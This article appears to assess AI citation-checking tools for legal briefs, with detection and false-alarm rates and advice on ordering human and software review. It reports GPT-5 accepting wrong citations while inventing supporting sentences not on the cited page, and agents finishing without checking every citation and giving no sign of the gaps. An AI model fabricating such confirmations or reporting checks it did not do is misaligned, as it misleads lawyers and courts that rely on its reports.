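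The agent's performance varied greatly by type of error. It caught every non-existent case and every mismatched case name, 95.2% of misquotes and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings. A checker built on Westlaw could do better on page numbers, which free databases often lack, but using Westlaw would not alone improve its performance on other errors.

Going by the percentages, the agent missed 49 of 314 faults. In 18 of those cases it reached its limit of 30 steps first, and another 15 misses were lapses such as finishing before it had checked every citation. The absence of a flag can therefore mean that the software did not check. Citation checkers should list what they did not check, particularly for long briefs. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations, while the typical excerpt had two.

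False alarms are a bigger problem. Only 40.8% of the agent's flags were correct, or about one false flag per excerpt. Some of these false flags were for real cases missing from CourtListener. Of the 132 such citations in the test, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% as false and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%.

Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 4.8. It caught only 62.8% of the faults, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. The difference matters more in an ordinary draft, where faults are much rarer than in this test. If the rates carried over to a draft with 40 citations, 2% of them false, GPT-5 would raise about 15 false flags and Claude Code between two and three. GPT-5 would also catch more errors, but each additional one would require roughly 70 more needless lookups, or about six hours of work at five minutes per lookup. A firm might accept this for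 a Supreme Court brief but not for a routine motion.

Verma's experiment tested fourteen model configurations only on whether a citation supports its sentence. The software supplied the source, so the models did not have to search for it.

| What Verma changed | Share caught, court opinions | Share caught, briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the case with an unrelated one | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Replaced it with another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | not tested |
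| Changed only the page number | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The paper emphasises the last row, but the middle row, where a related case replaces the right one, is closer to a misgrounded citation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 93.0% of those substitutions and wrongly flagged 7.7% of valid citations, or about three in a 40-citation draft, which is accurate enough to be useful. A wrong page number often does less harm, because the case may still support the point elsewhere. Some apparent misses may have been correct, since legal analysts agreed with the test's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

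GPT-5's explanations are more worrying than its scores. One altered citation referred to page 371 of *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* for the principle that courts must read statements in context, but that page is about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on the page. For roughly two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, its explanation included a similar claim that the page expressly supported the point.

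A lawyer who reads such an explanation instead of the page is relying on a second hallucination. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time, which an ordinary text search would have shown.

These tests do not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. The commercial products are harder to assess because Black's guide describes several but gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any of them. According to the guide, LawDroid CiteCheck AI compares citations with public databases and colour-codes them as valid or invalid, and BriefCatch RealityCheck also looks for misquotes and mischaracterised holdings.

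The difference in scope matters because "valid" may mean only that the case exists. Coverage also matters, because about 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from genuine briefs were not in CourtListener. In a brief with forty sound citations, a tool that relied on CourtListener alone would fail to confirm about four.

### Whether a clean report makes people check less

A lawyer who sees forty green ticks from an automated checker can easily justify reading no further. No published study measures how often lawyers do this, but Skitka's first cockpit experiment offers a parallel. Students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without it, and a lawyer likewise gets no warning when a checker fails to flag an error.

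AI reviewers behave similarly when they receive another tool's report. Liu and Gao had eleven model configurations inspect software with the help of notes from an analysis program, some of which were deliberately false. Notes falsely assuring the models that the software was safe lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. Unlike an assurance, an alarm tends to prompt a search for the problem.

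Instructions did not reliably fix this. Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to be checked seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared on new data. Verifying each claim in a separate step, then showing the model those that failed, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. Another model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

This experiment was on software and language models, so its results are only suggestive about lawyers. They apply more directly to firms that connect several AI tools. If the second tool has access to the first tool's record that a citation was verified, the two checks are not independent.

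Some complacency is tolerable if the checker is good enough. Suppose a lawyer working alone catches a share *h* of some type of error, and the checker catches a share *m*. After a clean report, the lawyer catches a share *h′* of what the checker missed. The checker reduces the number of missed errors as long as:

(1 − *m*) × (1 − *h′*) < 1 − *h*

The table applies this to GPT-5's detection rates, assuming that the lawyer alone would catch 80% of every type of error.

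| Error | Caught by GPT-5 | What the lawyer must still catch to match working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case or mismatched name | 100% | Nothing |
| Misquote | 95.2% | Nothing |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | Nothing |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 58% of the rest |
| Controlling case left out | Not checked | 80% |

On these figures, a lawyer who stopped checking quotations after a clean report would still let through fewer misquotes than one working without the software. The danger is that the lawyer will also trust the report on errors the software does not check. If the lawyer stops looking for contrary authority, for example, the brief will be worse in that respect than if the software had not been used. A tool that only looks up case names does not check for misquotes or misgrounded citations, so those errors belong in the last row too.

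The calculation probably overstates how well the lawyer would do, because the errors GPT-5 misses tend to be the difficult ones. Someone who catches 80% of all misrepresented holdings may catch far fewer of those, even with the same effort. False flags could also make lawyers less careful over time. Liu and Gao note that programmers give false alarms as a main reason for not using analysis tools, and a lawyer who has dismissed fourteen false flags may dismiss the fifteenth flag without looking.

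The order of the checks can limit these problems. Software can first look up every case and search for every quotation, so that lawyers aren't paid to find invented cases. The AI checker's opinion on whether each case supports its sentence should stay hidden until the lawyer has recorded their own. The lawyer then rereads the source wherever the two disagree. This takes longer than reading only the flagged citations, but it preserves most of the independence that makes a second review useful.

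### Matching the second review to the error

No trial has compared these kinds of second review on the same briefs, so the table is a judgement based on separate experiments and on the material each reviewer examines.

| Second review | Suits | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup and text search | Non-existent cases, mismatched names, false quotations | Real cases that do not support the point |
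| AI checker with access to the opinions | A first pass for misgrounded citations | Wrong pages where the database lacks page numbers, and omitted authority |
| Colleague who repeats the cite-check without seeing the first reviewer's notes | Wrong pages, altered words and citations the first reviewer skipped | Subtle misreadings, if neither reviewer knows the field |
| Colleague acting as an opponent | Misgrounded citations on which the argument depends, and omitted authority | Small slips in minor citations |

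If a firm can afford only one human second review, an adversarial review is probably a better choice than a second cite-check. Software already catches many of the errors that a second cite-check would find, but it has no comparable record of finding the case that the other side will use to win.
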